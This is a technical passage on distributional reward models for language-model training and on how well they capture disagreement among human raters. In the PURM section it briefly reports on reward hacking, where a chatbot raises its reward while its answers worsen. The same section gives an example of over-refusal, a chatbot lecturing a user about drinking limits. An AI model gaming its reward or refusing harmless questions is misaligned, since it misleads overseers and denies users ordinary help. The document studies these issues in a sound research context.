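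With two responses per prompt, even this much depends on generalisation. The head computes μ and σ from a response's features, using the same weights for every prompt. If responses like a, b and c meet in different pairs under thousands of different prompts, one set of weights has to fit all those win rates, and a wide curve for responses like a may fit them best. Li and colleagues note that in their own model a single pair constrains only the sum of the two variances, so any differences in variance between individual responses have to come from a head that learns from many comparisons.

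This can work well if opinions about similar responses vary by about the same amount whatever the prompt. It fails if one kind of response is always compared with the same other kind. For example, if raters only ever compared long answers with short ones, we could not tell from the data whether opinions vary about the long answers or the short ones. The scale of the scores can also differ between prompts. Raters never compare responses to different prompts, so a model flexible enough to treat each prompt separately could stretch the scores for one prompt and shrink those for another without changing any prediction.

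When Fang and colleagues trained a plain mean-variance model on HelpSteer2, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. People could really disagree more, or less, about responses that are better liked on average. But we would also expect the variance head to mostly repeat information from the mean if the comparisons gave it little to learn from.

### Ways to fix the scale

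Li and colleagues add three penalties to the loss. The first grows with the logarithm of each variance, because the model can reduce its loss on a wrong ranking by inflating the variances. The second applies when the chosen response's mean is not far enough above the rejected one's, and the third keeps the means close to zero. Their model also adds a preset amount of variance to each score that depends on how much noise the partly generated image contains. These terms make training more stable and set one scale for the scores, but they reflect the designers' choices and add no information about raters.

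Fang and colleagues instead add two labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16 percent put it above the high one, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, the standard deviation is the distance between the thresholds divided by the distance between the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the two shares.

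The paper proves that these labels determine the mean and variance for every response if the scores follow bell curves. In its experiments, the labels also weakened the correlation between means and standard deviations. But those labels came from an existing reward model or a language model judge, which gave each response one score that the researchers then checked against the thresholds. With one score per response, the fitted spread mainly reflects how hard that score is to predict. To measure disagreement among people, several people would have to label similar responses. Ratings could also set the scale, as in Lou and colleagues' version.

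### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, keep the two bell curves but change the assumption about how raters choose. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula, the response with the higher draw always wins. In the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), the draws set the scores and the rater then chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the higher draw usually wins but not always. Training on one comparison works as follows:

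1. The head outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each response.
2. The model calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the two scores, again assuming independent draws.
3. It samples many possible gaps by multiplying standard normal random numbers by that standard deviation and adding the mean. Sampling this way lets gradients pass back to both outputs.
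4. It applies the logistic function to each sampled gap and averages the results, which gives the predicted chance that the chosen response wins.
5. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance.

If every standard deviation is zero, training reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. Otherwise, training lowers the variances when the model ranks a pair correctly and raises them when it ranks the pair incorrectly. Suppose the chosen response scores exactly 1 point higher than the rejected one. The model then gives it a 73 percent chance of being preferred. If the gap instead varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the average chance falls to about 65 percent, because the logistic function flattens out above zero and low draws reduce the average more than high draws raise it. With a mean gap of −1, the same spread raises the chance from 27 to about 35 percent.

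*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) computes the same kind of average without sampling, using an approximation that David MacKay published in 1992. The approximation applies the logistic function once, to the mean gap divided by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the gap.

The approximation also suggests that the scale problem largely remains in practice, so PURM can learn little about the size of the spread. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number does now change the predictions, because the Bradley-Terry step adds a fixed amount of randomness to every comparison. But if a model has no spread, doubling all its means and giving every response a standard deviation of about 2 changes the predictions by little more than one percentage point. A real dataset would rarely measure win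 rates precisely enough to tell these two models apart.

**Uncertainty as overlap.** Sun, Cheng and colleagues don't use σ directly as the uncertainty of a response. They argue that a wide curve matters little if it is far from the other curves, since the responses are then hard to confuse. Instead they use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For two bell curves it is

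√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical curves and near 0 for curves that are far apart. The uncertainty u of a response is the average overlap between its curve and the curves of many other responses.

This is a questionable measure of disagreement. Suppose most responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one contested response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The ordinary responses' curves overlap completely with each other, so their uncertainty is close to 1. The contested response has an uncertainty of only 0.69 because its wider curve overlaps less with the others. Overlap also falls when a response's mean is extreme, and a chatbot that exploits flaws in its reward model may well receive extreme scores.

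Sun, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they used overlap to counter reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to raise its reward while its answers get worse. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets, then used each one to train a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PURM's reward for a response was μ − 10u, so uncertainty could lower the reward by up to 10 points. During training, PURM estimated u by comparing each new response with up to a million recent ones.

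GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers to test prompts against answers from GPT-4o. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B won 14.6 percent of the time. The table shows the highest win rate with each reward model and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward model | Step | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Average of five Bradley-Terry models | 896 | 47.0% |
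| Lowest score from the five models | 896 | 50.3% |
| Average of the five minus a variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Multi-head Bayesian ensemble | 832 | 40.7% |
| Model trained on augmented data | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM kept improving the chatbot for 1.5 times as long as the Bradley-Terry model did, and its best win rate was 5.6 points higher. It also beat the ensembles of five models, which take about five times as much compute to run. The difference showed up in answers to harmless questions that sound risky. The chatbot trained with Bradley-Terry rewards lectured a user for asking how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the one trained with PURM discussed recommended limits.

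The gain seems to come from the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0, PURM performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and with a weight of 50 the chatbot failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalising σ instead of overlap worked less well than the full method. The comparison probably favours PURM somewhat, because the researchers tried several penalty weights for PURM but took the ensemble's variance-penalty weight from an earlier paper. They also tested only one small chatbot with one AI judge.

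Fang and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. In their PPO experiment, a plain mean-variance model quickly led to reward hacking, as did a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. They appear to have used the predicted mean as the reward, so the variance would have played no role. When they used their two-threshold model to pick the best of several responses, ranking by a lower quantile gave better choices. So there is some evidence that penalising these variances helps, even though they may not measure disagreement among raters very well.

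### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The mean-variance model in *Diverging Preferences* uses more information from each rater. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair and could call it a tie or mark either response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treats a difference of 1 between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

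The model predicts the shares of these five labels by dividing the bell curve for the score gap into regions. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the raters' labels.

This makes a large difference for evenly split pairs. If the mean gap is zero, Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula predicts a 50-50 split whatever the variance. With the cut-offs, the variance changes the predicted labels:

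| Standard deviation of the gap | a significantly better | a slightly better | Tie | b slightly better | b significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The cut-offs also fix the scale, since doubling all the means and standard deviations would turn many ties and slight preferences into significant ones. The labels for one pair can now determine both the mean and the standard deviation of the gap. They still can't determine how much of that spread comes from each response, so with only two responses per prompt the model still relies on generalisation across prompts. If the correlation between scores were known, three responses could be enough to separate the spreads, one fewer than with plain comparisons.

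The paper also drops the assumption that the two scores are independent, which can make a model wrong about a pair even when it has the right curve for each response. It gives the gap a variance of

σa² + σb² − 2ρσaσb,

where ρ is the correlation between the scores. When ρ is high, raters who like one response tend to like the other, and two wide curves can produce a narrow gap. The training procedure sets ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a factor of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the researchers choose on development data.

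If 90 percent of raters call a pair a tie, for example, the gap's standard deviation must be about 0.3. With independent scores and equally wide curves, each response's standard deviation could be only 0.21. With a factor of 1, ρ is 0.9 and the standard deviations can be 0.68. The model can then represent two somewhat contested responses that most raters consider equally good.

The share of ties is a crude substitute for the correlation. In the earlier example of generous and harsh raters who all slightly prefer a to b, the scores are perfectly correlated. But there are no ties, so the procedure sets ρ to 0 and the model again has to shrink both curves. The procedure also needs raters' labels to calculate ρ, so it can't calculate ρ for a new, unlabeled pair. The paper uses ρ only in training and evaluates the model with the means and standard deviations alone.

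Without the correlation term, having several raters judge the same pair wouldn't matter much, because minimizing the divergence is equivalent to minimizing the average negative log probability of the individual labels, which a developer could do with one rater per pair. The gain would come mainly from recording ties and strength of preference, which are easy to add when collecting new data but impossible to recover from a dataset that stores only the winner.

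As with ratings, raters may use the scale differently. *Diverging Preferences* applies the same cut-offs to everyone, so part of the spread it predicts may reflect differences in how raters use the word "significantly".

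## What does a categorical head add, and how is it trained?

A categorical head predicts a separate probability for each score on a fixed list, instead of the bell curve that a mean-variance head predicts, so its distributions can have more than one peak. Siththaranjan and colleagues train both heads on the same comparisons, so the categorical head receives no extra information about raters.

### From ten levels to one probability

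The head has ten outputs, f₁ to f₁₀, one for each of ten evenly spaced scores: 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. A softmax function turns the outputs into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀)).

As with the mean-variance head, the model draws a score for each response independently and the higher draw wins. Two draws from a short list often land on the same level, so the model counts a tie as half a win. The chance that response a wins is

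P(a preferred to b) = P(a's draw is higher) + ½ × P(the draws are equal).

To calculate this, the model adds up the probabilities of all 100 pairs of levels, each weighted by 1, ½ or 0. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

Suppose there are only three score levels. Response a has probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent, from lowest to highest, and response b has 50, 30 and 20 percent. A score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b 55 percent of the time and equal to it 29 percent of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, a's chance of winning is 69.5 percent. The loss is 0.36 if the rater picks a and 1.19 if the rater picks b.

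Siththaranjan and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, which they found made training more stable. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the ten levels. It is 0 if one level has all the probability and 2.30 if all are equally likely. The bonus subtracts 0.1 times the average entropy from the loss, which favours wider distributions.

The bonus is small, but it matters wherever the comparisons don't determine the spread. If every rater prefers a to b, the model could put a at the top level and b at the bottom one, for a loss of 0. Spreading a evenly over the top five levels and b over the bottom five predicts the same choices and lowers the loss to −0.16. If raters split evenly, any two identical distributions predict the split, and the bonus makes the loss lowest for the widest ones. Some of the spread that a categorical head predicts therefore comes from the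 bonus rather than from the raters.

Some of the labels came from GPT-3.5 rather than human raters. In HH-RLHF, most prompts in the harmlessness half try to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could guess from the prompt whether the raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. To hide this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When they asked it to use the original criterion, it agreed with the original label 63 percent of the time.

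### What a bell curve can't fit

Consider five levels, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three responses:

- Response a has half its probability at 0 and half at 1.
- Response b has all its probability at 0.5.
- Response c has all its probability at 0.75.

A mean-variance head can't reproduce preferences in which response a wins half its comparisons with b and half with c, but c always beats b. Two responses with bell-curve scores split their comparisons evenly only if their means are equal, so b and c would both need the same mean as a. They would then split their comparisons with each other evenly too.

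It can get very close, though. If b and c have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.2, and a has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, then a beats b 52 percent of the time and c 48 percent of the time, while c almost always beats b. As in the earlier three-response example, widening a's curve further keeps improving the fit. The categorical head fits the data with scores that stay between 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry model does much worse. In its best fit, c beats b only 82 percent of the time, and a beats b 68 percent.

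Any exact fit with independent draws needs the two peaks, because it must put half of a's probability below b and half above c. If the draws aren't independent, as with the generous and harsh raters described earlier, the same choices could come from a population in which a is the only response that everyone scores the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with a similar structure. Each alternative was a number x between 0 and 1. All raters scored an alternative x if it was below 0.8. For the remaining alternatives, half the raters gave a score of 2x and the other half gave 0. The distributional models correctly predicted high variance for the alternatives above 0.8. Raters agreed on the other four fifths of the alternatives, which probably helped by giving the models a stable scale on which to place the contested ones.

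**Cycles.** Categorical distributions can also predict majorities that go round in a circle, which bell curves can't even approximate. The trick is the same as in non-transitive dice, a set of dice in which each one usually beats the next. Number the levels from 1 to 10 and give each response three equally likely levels:

| | Levels | Wins more often than not against |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 2, 4, 9 | Response b |
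| Response b | 1, 6, 8 | Response c |
| Response c | 3, 5, 7 | Response a |

Each response wins five of the nine possible draws against the next one, or 56 percent.

Groups of real raters can also have cyclic preferences. If a third of raters rank the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then each response beats the next by 67 to 33. Three independent score distributions can't reproduce this cycle, because their win rates can't all exceed about 62 percent. Training a chatbot usually requires one number per response, and ranking by a single number can't produce a cycle. With a categorical head, the response with the higher mean score can be predicted to lose, which can't happen with bell curves.

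### Only the order of the levels matters

The categorical loss uses the order of the levels but not the distance between them, and the entropy bonus uses only the probabilities. Replacing the ten evenly spaced scores with any other increasing list would therefore leave every prediction, loss and gradient unchanged.

The means and variances would not. The table shows the five-level example with three different spacings. It adds response d, with its probability split evenly between the first and third levels, and response e, with its probability split evenly between the fourth and fifth.

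| | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of b | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean of c | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of d | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of e | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

All three spacings predict the same choices. But among the first three responses, a has the highest mean with the second spacing and the lowest with the third. Which of d and e is more contested also depends on the spacing. We couldn't determine from any comparison data which column is right.

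In the Pell Grant example, suppose the ordinary response sits at the fifth of ten evenly spaced levels, and the response that mentions the grant has 80 percent of its probability at the fourth level and 20 percent at the tenth. The grant response loses 80 percent of comparisons with the ordinary one but has the higher mean, 0.47 against 0.44. If that 20 percent were at the sixth level instead, the grant response would lose just as often, but its mean would be only 0.38. Comparing the grant response with better responses could show which of them low-income students would rank below it, but not how much the grant is worth to those students.

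The same problem affects r², the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. Siththaranjan and colleagues use r² to summarise hidden context in a dataset. On the same mixed data, it was 0.41 for the categorical head and 0.53 for the mean-variance head, but a different spacing would have changed the categorical head's figure.

Ranking responses by a quantile is safer because the order is the same for every increasing list of scores. In the example, the 1 percent quantile is at the first level for a, the third for b and the fourth for c. A cautious developer who ranks by a low quantile therefore doesn't have to justify the spacing between scores. However, ten levels are coarse, and all responses with more than 1 percent of their probability at the bottom level have the same 1 percent quantile unless the developer interpolates between levels.

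Even the probabilities are not fully identifiable from win rates. With only two levels, a's chance of beating b is ½ plus half the difference between their probabilities of the top level. That chance is 60 percent whether the two probabilities are 50 and 30 percent or 90 and 70 percent. Adding 40 percentage points to every response's probability of the top level would leave every win rate in the dataset unchanged. With more levels, a similar shift works if the amount moved from the bottom level to the top for each response is proportional to 2 minus the total probability that response already has at those two levels. Such shifts can change how responses rank by a given quantile, so that ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when the spacing between levels changes.

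### Categories and ratings

A categorical head can avoid some of these problems by learning from labels that name a category directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, use six categories that combine helpfulness with harmlessness, and assign each a reward:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
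| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The target for each response is the share of people who would put it in each category. A commercial language model estimated these shares for 24,000 responses from HH-RLHF, then played various personas whose labels updated the estimates. The paper did not survey real people, so the distributions reflect a language model's estimate of how people disagree. If a target puts all its probability on one category, the method moves a little of it to a second.

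Li, Zhang and colleagues train the model with an optimal transport loss. This loss measures the least movement of probability needed to turn the predicted distribution into the target, weighting each move by the difference in reward between the two categories. Suppose 90 percent of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10 percent find it neutral and harmless. Two models predict the 90 percent correctly, but the first puts the other 10 percent in "not helpful, harmless" and the second puts it in "not helpful, harmful". The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the same for both because it depends only on the probabilities of the categories that people chose. The transport loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for the first model and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 for the second.

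The distance between "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" is zero because both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. The model therefore can't learn from this loss to distinguish a useless refusal from a useful answer to a dangerous request, which is the main conflict in HH-RLHF.

The method also needs the full distribution of labels for each response. With only one person's label per response, the model would minimize the average transport loss by putting all the probability at the median reward, so its prediction would no longer show any disagreement. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem because its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true share of each label.

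Some evidence suggests that the transport loss helps in practice. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained with different reward models, and people chose the best of five answers to prompts from a safety dataset. They chose the answer from the transport-loss version 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for cross-entropy and 17.0 percent for Bradley-Terry. They chose the answer from a version with the closely related Wasserstein loss 21.9 percent of the time, so details of the training may explain part of the gap.

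The five-way classifier in *Diverging Preferences* predicts the share of human raters in HelpSteer2 who gave a response each score from 1 to 5. It is trained with the same Kullback-Leibler loss as the paper's mean-variance model. With enough data, its predictions would converge to the true shares, so the size and position of each peak are identifiable. But raters may use the scale differently from one another, and the paper ranks responses by expected score, which assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5.

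To flag contested responses, the paper multiplies the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 if raters split evenly between 1 and 5, and 0.04 if all five scores are equally likely. It is 0 if raters split evenly between 2 and 4, so the measure misses moderate disagreement. It still identified contested pairs better than the paper's mean-variance model did. The classifier wouldn't work on MultiPref, which has no 1-to-5 ratings.

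### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, needs no new head. It prompts a language model to score a response from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 is normal and 7 to 9 is good. It takes the probabilities the model assigns to the nine digits as its next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The language model is then trained on about 130,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

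The paper derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a continuous version of this design. As in Sun, Shen and Ton's account, the formula follows if the gap between the two scores has a logistic distribution. If that distribution has a scale of 1 and a mean of m, where m is the difference between two fixed quality scores, the chance that the gap is above zero is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The gap is logistic if both scores follow Gumbel distributions (lopsided bell curves) with the same scale. Nine levels can only approximate this case.

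Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, this one gives no credit for ties, which can create peaks in the predicted distributions. Suppose raters are indifferent between a and b and split evenly. If both responses have all their probability on a score of 5, every pair of sampled scores is a tie and the loss is infinite. If both are spread evenly over the nine levels, the average loss is 0.81. If b stays at 5 while a has half its probability at 4 and half at 6, the loss falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value. Response a then has two peaks although nobody feels strongly about it. With half credit for ties, all three options would have a loss of 0.69.

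The paper also proves that moving some of a chosen response's probability up one score level never lowers that response's predicted chance of winning, and neither does moving some of the rejected response's probability down a level. When raters agree, training therefore pushes the chosen response's distribution towards 9 and the rejected response's towards 1, however small the difference in quality.

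An optional second stage, Region Flooding Tuning, adds a label of good, normal or bad for each response. When a good response is chosen over a bad one, the basic objective maximizes the probability that the good response scores 7 to 9 and the bad one scores 1 to 3. This objective doesn't favour a 9 over a 7, so the method expands the block of permitted score pairs into a triangle, which again pushes scores towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o labelled the general data, and people downgraded wrong answers to tasks such as maths and coding. Six experts labelled the role-play data, and at least two had to agree.

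These labels help place the scores on an absolute scale. On 100 good and 100 bad responses selected by experts, the model trained on comparisons alone generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Since comparisons can't determine an absolute level, this split around 5 must come from the prompt and from what the language model had already learned about numbers. The extra labels moved most scores into the 7-to-9 and 1-to-3 ranges. Changing to a 0-to-9 scale with unequal regions hardly affected benchmark accuracy, so the exact cut-offs don't seem to matter much for ranking.

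A single quality label per response doesn't record disagreement between raters. The paper also defines disagreement narrowly, as raters agreeing on which response is better but differing on the margin, such as when one sees good against normal and another sees good against bad. This excludes the more difficult case, in which raters prefer different responses.

### Sampling scores with a diffusion model

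*Diffusion Reward Models* does without a list of levels, and its distributions can in principle have any shape. The main version learns from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. It works as follows:

1. During training, the method adds a random amount of noise to a response's ratings.
2. A small network receives the noisy ratings and a language model's internal features for the response, and learns to predict the noise.
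3. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps.
4. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 sample scores.

If similar responses received some high ratings and some low ones, some samples should end up high and others low, with few in between.

A second version is trained on 273,000 comparisons, with made-up target scores of 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. If raters choose a certain kind of response 60 percent of the time, 60 percent of its targets are 0.5 and the rest are −0.5. The predicted distribution would then have two peaks whether raters' preferences were strong or weak. This version also has a Bradley-Terry term, which averages the loss over noisy score estimates instead of averaging the win probabilities and then taking the loss. The paper shows that the result is never lower than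 the loss computed from the full distributions. Averaging in this order also means that, unlike in PURM, more spread around the same average score gap always raises the term.

The paper's evidence that the peaks are real comes from the ratings version, whose samples it compares with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The paper counts an output as having several peaks if its samples fall into separate regions of the rating scale.

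| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks for helpfulness | Several peaks for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by at most 1 | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Differ by 2 or more | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Include both low and high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

So the peaks track disagreement, but not closely. Helpfulness ratings differ by 2 or more for 43.5 percent of all responses. The combined figures imply that about 45 percent of outputs have several peaks, and that ratings differ by 2 or more for about 53 percent of those, roughly 10 percentage points above the overall rate. The human ratings form separate clusters for 28 percent of responses, although three to five raters may be too few to reveal every cluster.

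The paper also measures how far the sampled distributions are from the human ones. For helpfulness, the sampled distributions were closer on all three measures than a baseline that predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every response. Their average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on Wasserstein distance but slightly worse on the other two measures. None of the baselines was a categorical or mean-variance head that adapts to each response, so the results don't show that allowing a distribution of any shape improves on simpler distributions.

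Another reason for caution is that the sampling procedure multiplies the influence of the response's text by 7 at each step, which can distort the learned distribution. This setting gave the best accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Using 100 steps instead of 10 would normally make the samples more faithful, but it reduced accuracy from 65.6 to 49.4 percent. The settings that rank responses best may therefore not best reproduce how people's ratings vary.

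## How do quantile-regression reward models work, and where do comparisons enter?

Quantile regression fixes a list of probabilities and learns the matching quantiles, the scores that those shares of the ratings fall below, whereas a categorical head fixes a list of scores and learns the probability of each. A comparison contains no score, so the quantiles have to be learned from ratings. Dorka's Quantile Reward Model, the main design of this kind, uses comparisons only to help decide how much weight each rated attribute gets.

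### Estimating a quantile

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, describe the standard loss, which dates from 1978. For a quantile level τ, a guess q and a rating y, the pinball loss is

τ × (y − q) if the rating is at or above the guess, and
(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the rating is below it.

At a level of 0.5, the loss penalizes guessing too high and guessing too low equally, so the best guess is the median. At 0.1, it penalizes guessing too high nine times as much as guessing too low by the same amount, so the best guess is near the bottom of the ratings.

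Suppose three of ten people rate a response 1 and the other seven rate it 5. The table shows the average loss for three guesses.

| Guess | Loss at the 20% level | Loss at the 50% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The best guess is 1 for the 20 percent quantile and 5 for the 50 percent quantile. Ordinary regression would predict the mean, 3.8, a rating that nobody gave. If we estimate quantiles at 5 percent steps, the estimates are 1 up to the 25 percent level and 5 from the 35 percent level. We can see from the jump that there are two groups and roughly how large each is, so quantile regression can represent two peaks.

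Quantiles fitted separately can cross. For example, the estimate for the 20th percentile can end up above the one for the 25th, which is impossible in a real distribution. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting the estimates fixes this without raising the total pinball loss. Quantiles that run from the 5th to the 95th percentile can also miss a small group of raters. If 4 percent of raters hate a response that everyone else loves, none of these quantiles will reflect their low scores.

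### The Quantile Reward Model

Dorka's design extends ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts one value for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and the readability of code. The Quantile Reward Model predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute instead. It scores a response as follows:

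1. Llama-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, turns the prompt and response into a list of numerical features. Its weights come from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and stay frozen throughout.
2. For each attribute, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles from 5 to 95 percent. Each one is a weighted sum of the features, which Dorka fits with the pinball loss to at most 60,000 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
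3. A penalty for verbosity adjusts the estimates, because ratings of most attributes tend to rise with verbosity.
4. A gating network, which is a small neural network that receives only the prompt's features, gives each attribute a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
5. The model averages the attributes' quantiles at each level, using those weights.

If g₁ to g₁₉ are the weights, the final quantile at level τ is

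Q(τ) = g₁Q₁(τ) + … + g₁₉Q₁₉(τ).

The weights depend on the prompt because different attributes matter for different requests. In an example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, safety should count heavily for a prompt likely to trigger unsafe answers but hardly matters for a maths problem.

Comparisons train the gating network. For each response in a pair, the model calculates the mean of the final distribution, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two means. ArmoRM's version of this step multiplies the difference by a learned constant. Two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so without the constant the model could never predict a win probability above 73 percent. The 361 quantile regressions don't change during this stage, so raters' choices can shift weight between attributes but can't widen or narrow any attribute's distribution.

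They don't determine the spread of the final distribution either. Suppose everyone rates response a 0.6 for correctness, while half the raters give its style 0.2 and the other half give it 1. Response b averages 0.5 on both attributes. The means differ by 0.1 whatever the weights, so every set of weights predicts the same choices for this pair. But the distribution for response a has no spread if all the weight is on correctness, and two peaks far apart if all the weight is on style.

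Comparisons also influence the reward model indirectly, because the model that supplies the frozen features learned those features from comparisons. If it dropped information about what divides raters because that information didn't help predict the winner, linear regressions on the features can't recover it.

### Averaging quantiles or mixing distributions

The formula above averages scores at the same quantile level, so it doesn't produce a mixture, which would average probabilities. Dorka nevertheless describes the final output as a mixture of the attributes' distributions and argues that conflicting preferences appear in it as separate peaks.

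If all raters give a useful answer to a dangerous request a 1 for helpfulness and a 0 for safety, an equally weighted mixture of the two score distributions would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. Averaging their quantiles with the same weights gives 0.5 at every level, so the model predicts a score of 0.5 with complete certainty, as it would for a response that all raters score 0.5 on both.

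Fakoor and colleagues combine two bell curves, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Mixing them produces two peaks, while averaging their quantiles produces a single bell curve between them. With equal weights, both results have a mean of 2, but the standard deviation is about 1.08 for the mixture and 0.38 for the quantile average. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining predictions, the mixture's extra spread comes from disagreement between the means. In a reward model, this disagreement is the conflict between attributes, which the Quantile Reward Model leaves out.

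Averaging the quantiles always gives the same mean as a true mixture. The gating network learns only from means, so its loss on any comparison would be the same with either method, and comparison data cannot be used to tell which one describes raters better.

The final distribution can still have two peaks after averaging if the distribution for one attribute has two. If 30 percent of people rate an answer's helpfulness 0, 70 percent rate it 1 and everyone rates its correctness 0.5, then with equal weights, 30 percent of the final distribution is at 0.25 and 70 percent is at 0.75. These peaks are half as far apart as the peaks in helpfulness.

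Quantile averaging gives the exact distribution of raters' weighted total scores if they all use the same weights and if raters who are harsher on one attribute are harsher on all of them. The second condition may hold when some raters are generally generous and others generally harsh. But besides hiding disagreement about the total, the method can also predict disagreement that doesn't exist. Suppose half the raters give an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every rater's total is 0.5, but the model would predict that half the totals are 0 and half are 1.

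A true mixture would be right under the different assumption that each person judges by a single attribute and each weight is the share of people who judge by that attribute. The weights are trained on mean scores, so there is little reason to expect them to match those shares.

### Whose ratings the quantiles describe

The quantiles can only describe disagreement among people if people gave the ratings. For most of the 19 attributes, they didn't.

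| Dataset | Attributes | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 5 | About 200 people |
| BeaverTails-30k | 1 | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 5 | GPT-4 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 5 | Language model |
| Prometheus | 1 | Language model |
| Argilla-Capybara | 1 | Language model |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 1 | Language model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | Shares one with UltraFeedback | Language model |

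People rated 6 of the attributes and language models rated 13. A wide distribution for honesty or code style reflects how scores from GPT-4 or a similar judge vary across responses, which may have little to do with how people differ.

Another limitation of the human ratings is that only one person rated each response, so they contain no direct evidence of disagreement between raters. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had contractors score each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, without comparing it with other responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, the paper on the dataset's successor, that each response had a single rater. In the 30,000-example version of BeaverTails, which Dorka used, a single crowdworker marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A later and larger version, which *BeaverTails* (2023) also describes, does contain some direct evidence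 of disagreement. It has 3.34 labels per answer on average, and the crowdworkers agreed on safety about 82 percent of the time.

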